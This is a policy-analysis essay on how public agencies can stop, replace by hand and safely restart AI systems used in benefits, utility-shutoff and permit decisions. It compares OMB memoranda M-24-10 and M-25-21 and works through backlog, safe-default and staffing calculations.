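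The Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, made parts of this binding on federal agencies from 1 December 2024. Four months later, M-25-21 replaced it:

| Practice | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Required when a human can't practicably intervene at once | Kept for high-impact AI generally, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
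| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable, through a "fallback and escalation system" | Kept "when appropriate", without the fallback system |
| Other human oversight where no appeal is possible | Required | Dropped |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Dropped, except in pilots when possible |
| Telling people that AI use led to an adverse decision | Required | Dropped |
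| Stopping AI whose risks the agency can't control | Required | Kept, and the agency needs a plan for discontinuing AI that performs poorly |

The review, opt-out and notice rules in M-24-10 covered only AI that affected people's rights, which included most benefits decisions.

The new fail-safe rule covers more systems because it no longer depends on whether a human could step in. But an agency that has never built fail-safes could argue that adding one would be inconsistent with its existing practices.

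Losing the opt-out matters less for benefit fraud than it appears from the table, because the Office of Management and Budget had exempted AI used solely to detect fraud. Chief AI officers could also waive the opt-out if it would cause the agency undue hardship. The loss matters more for someone who struggles with an automated application and would rather deal with a person.

M-24-10's "fallback" served only people who wanted to contest what the AI had done to them, so it was a form of appeal. Neither memorandum's minimum practices require an agency to have enough trained staff to keep deciding cases when the AI is off. Other federal policies on information systems still apply, but restoring a system does not provide the staff to decide cases while it is down.

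### Stopping the system

An agency should write down in advance what will make it stop using the AI, because staff who have to decide this during a failure may wait too long. Wrong answers from a running system are harder to notice than a crash, and Vought also warns of AI that "silently declines to take an action".

An office can catch some of these failures by counting the AI's outputs. Suppose it handles 1,000 renewals a day and the AI normally recommends ending 60. If the cases are independent, chance would typically move that count by seven or eight. A count above 90 or below 30 almost certainly means that the software, the data or the mix of claimants has changed. Counting would not catch an update that still flagged 60 people but chose the wrong ones, so the office also needs triggers based on complaints, planted errors and unannounced changes by the vendor.

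The agency is responsible for stopping a non-compliant system and has to decide who may act for it. A shift supervisor should be able to stop the AI immediately, without asking the vendor. Only a senior official who has seen the test results should be able to restart it. Households can lose their income if the AI is stopped too late, which is worse than the hours of slower work caused by a needless stop.

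Staff also have to believe that they are allowed to act. The White House cites a case in which a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down an explanation, her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

The supervisor can sometimes stop only part of the software's work. If the fault affects only terminations, for example, the office can hold those and let the software keep renewing benefits. But someone has to check a sample of the renewals first, because an update that misreads wage records may have affected both.

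### Safe defaults for pending cases

Until an officer reaches a case, the agency needs a safe default, which is the result that applies in the meantime. It differs between services because doing nothing has different consequences:

| Pending case | Default | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Existing benefit | Keep paying | Whether the law ends the benefit on a fixed date unless an official renews it |
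| New benefit claim | None that is safe, so decide urgent claims first | Whether the agency may make an interim payment |
| Shutoff for non-payment | Suspend it | Whether the hold has reached the remote switch |
| Permit application | Depends on the law | Whether a missed deadline approves the permit, refuses it or has no effect |

Continuing a benefit during an outage can mean paying people who no longer qualify, but stopping it can leave a household without money for food or rent. The agency can usually bear the first mistake more easily than the household can bear the second. The agency should decide in advance whether it will try to recover overpayments, since doing so would put some families in debt because of the agency's outage.

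Suspending shutoffs costs a utility little. If it postpones 200 disconnections for five days and each household uses $4 of electricity a day, the extra debt is at most $4,000. Automatic safety shutoffs must still work. Reconnections must also continue, because a customer who has just paid shouldn't stay without power while the billing system is down. Customers with prepay meters need similar protection if the failure prevents them from adding credit.

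Delaying permit decisions during an outage can be unsafe because some laws treat an application as approved if the agency misses its deadline. Suppose 40 applications for raised decks reach that deadline during an outage, and 5% of the designs have a structural fault. If nobody acts, the city will approve about two dangerous decks without review. Officers should decide these applications first, or ask the applicants to agree to an extension if the law allows it. If a missed deadline has no legal effect, they can wait behind more urgent applications, although the delay still costs builders money.

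### Working by hand and restarting

Officers can decide cases by hand only if they can open the payslips, plans and meter readings without the AI. Vought advises federal agencies to retain rights to their data and to consider contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in. Those rights are of little use during an outage if only the vendor's product can display the files. A daily export to a separate, secure system would solve this. It should list every pending case with its deadline, a phone number and any recorded medical need.

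Officers then have to pick out the urgent cases. They shouldn't use the failed AI for this, or scores it produced the day before. They can use a short written rule, such as putting claimants with no money for food and households with medical equipment first.

Decisions made without the AI need the same evidence, reasons and notices as usual. If managers keep the old daily target, as they will be tempted to do, an officer who handled 50 files a day with the AI will have only about eight minutes for each one without it. The case file should record that the officer worked without the AI, so that an auditor doesn't attribute the decision to the AI-assisted process.

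Before the software resumes processing new cases, staff have to enter the decisions they made by hand. Otherwise, an officer may continue Anna Bakker's housing benefit on Tuesday and the system may end it the following Monday based on old data. The White House recommends entering a corrected decision in every part of the automated system and undoing the effects of the old one.

Staff must also review decisions made before anyone noticed the failure, because switching a system off doesn't correct its earlier mistakes. If the faulty update arrived on Friday and nobody noticed until Monday, Friday's decisions need checking too. For a system withdrawn after years of use, this review can be the largest part of the work. When Michigan's unemployment agency stopped the automatic fraud findings by MiDAS in 2015, it still had tens of thousands of past findings to review. Because that withdrawal was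 deliberate, it offers little evidence of how an office copes with a sudden crash.

Before restarting the repaired system, staff can test it on the cases that officers decided by hand, without sending any letters. A five-day stop at 400 cases a day provides 2,000 of them. Staff can then examine every case where the system and the officer disagree. They should also check a sample of the agreements, because both can be wrong. If the system recommends ending 120 benefits and none of the recommendations is wrong, its true error rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. The hand-decided cases may also be unrepresentative, because officers will have chosen urgent ones first.

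An agency that can't inspect the vendor's model can still test it by submitting cases and observing the results. M-25-21 allows that method for testing before deployment, and a repair may well count as a change that requires reassessment. In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget encouraged agencies to introduce updated features gradually. A benefits office could restart with 100 files a day and have officers check every adverse recommendation before adding more files.

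### Twenty staff and 1,000 cases a day

Suppose 20 staff working seven-hour days decide 1,000 cases a day with AI and 400 without it. Each case then takes about 8 minutes of staff time with AI and 21 minutes by hand. If 1,000 new cases arrive each day, an outage adds 600 cases a day to the backlog, and after five days 3,000 people are waiting.

Restarting the AI doesn't clear this backlog. An office that can decide exactly 1,000 cases a day needs all of that capacity for new arrivals, so the 3,000 would remain. If it has spare capacity of 100 cases a day, it needs 30 working days, or six weeks, to clear them. The calculation is simple enough for any agency to repeat with its own figures:

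- Backlog = days of outage × (cases arriving each day − cases decided by hand each day)
- Working days to clear it = backlog ÷ spare daily capacity after the restart

| Situation | Decided by hand each day | Backlog at restart | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 staff, five-day outage | 400 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 20 staff, ten-day outage | 400 | 6,000 | 60 |
| 20 staff and 10 trained colleagues, five-day outage | 600 | 2,000 | 20 |
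| 20 staff who are out of practice, five-day outage | 300 | 3,500 | 35 |

If a court permanently forbids the system, the backlog grows by 600 cases a day. To keep up by hand, the agency would need 50 officers or a simpler procedure that takes less than half as long.

The order in which officers take cases determines how the delay is shared. If they always take the oldest case first, nobody in the five-day example waits more than about three working days, although the backlog lasts six weeks. If they take each day's new cases first and use only spare capacity for old ones, the last of the 3,000 people waits 30 working days after the restart. The second method may look better in response times for new claims, but it is much worse for the people delayed by the outage.

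Even three days is too long for someone who has no food, so officers have to decide urgent cases first. If 100 of the 1,000 daily cases are urgent, officers can decide all of them on the day they arrive and still have time for 300 others. Reading each new case for one minute to find the urgent ones would take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day, which would reduce the number decided by hand from 400 to about 350. It would be quicker to ask on the application form whether the household will run out of food or medicine this week, though some people in need will leave the question blank.

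### Whether officials can still do the work

The figure of 400 cases a day depends on officers remembering how to decide a claim without help. That was probably a safer assumption in 2022, when the White House noted that paper and phone processes generally remained in place alongside automated access to government benefits. Staff who ran those processes practised the work every day. If an agency closes those processes, officers hired later may never learn how to do the work.

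It is uncertain how much skill officials lose by using AI. Crootof and colleagues describe a worry that doctors' skills will fade, but this is a prediction rather than a measurement. The Los Angeles trial of chatbot advice compared caseworkers who had help with others who didn't, so it can't show whether months of using a chatbot made anyone worse at working alone.

The risk that staff will lose their skills probably depends on which part of the job the software takes over. Toronto's plan reviewers still examine every application in full, so they keep practising. An officer who sees only the cases that the AI has flagged gets plenty of practice with suspicious files but little with ordinary ones. It is also easier to remember how to look up a date on a payslip than how to apply a rule that affects a dozen claimants a year.

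An agency can measure how much its officers' ability to decide files without AI declines. It could randomly choose some officers to decide a few files without AI each month, while the rest use it for every file. After six months, both groups would decide the same set of test files unaided. Accuracy matters as much as speed, because officers who still decide 400 cases a day but make twice as many mistakes would leave no visible backlog.

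### The cost of drills and reserve staff

Practice without the AI reduces output. If each of the 20 officers works one day a month without it, each decides 20 cases that day instead of 50, so the office loses 600 decisions a month. The office has spare capacity for about 2,100 decisions a month, so it can absorb the loss without a backlog if the officers take turns.

A full drill should happen less often but cover the whole procedure, including stopping the system, opening the exported files and entering the results afterwards. Officers should practise without the AI's case summaries, which they would not have in an outage.

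Permanent reserve staff are much more expensive. The office would need 30 more officers to decide all 1,000 cases by hand. At $300 a day each for 220 days a year, they would cost nearly $2 million a year. With one five-day outage a year, the agency would pay about $660 for each of the 3,000 cases it kept out of the backlog. Most of those people would otherwise have waited about three days.

Borrowing ten trained officers from other teams for the five days would cost $15,000 and keep 1,000 cases out of the backlog, or $15 per case. Their own work would wait, and they would need regular drills too. Repairing the system in two days instead of five would cut the backlog from 3,000 cases to 1,200, but faster repairs would not help if the agency had withdrawn the system because its decisions were unlawful.

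Reserve staff are most needed where there is no safe default. An agency can let most renewals wait a week if benefits continue automatically, because the delay does households little harm. Borrowed officers should first handle claims from new applicants with no income, who can't wait that long. A utility that has suspended shutoffs needs only enough people to handle reconnections and medical calls. A permit office needs enough qualified reviewers for the applications that would otherwise be approved by default that week.
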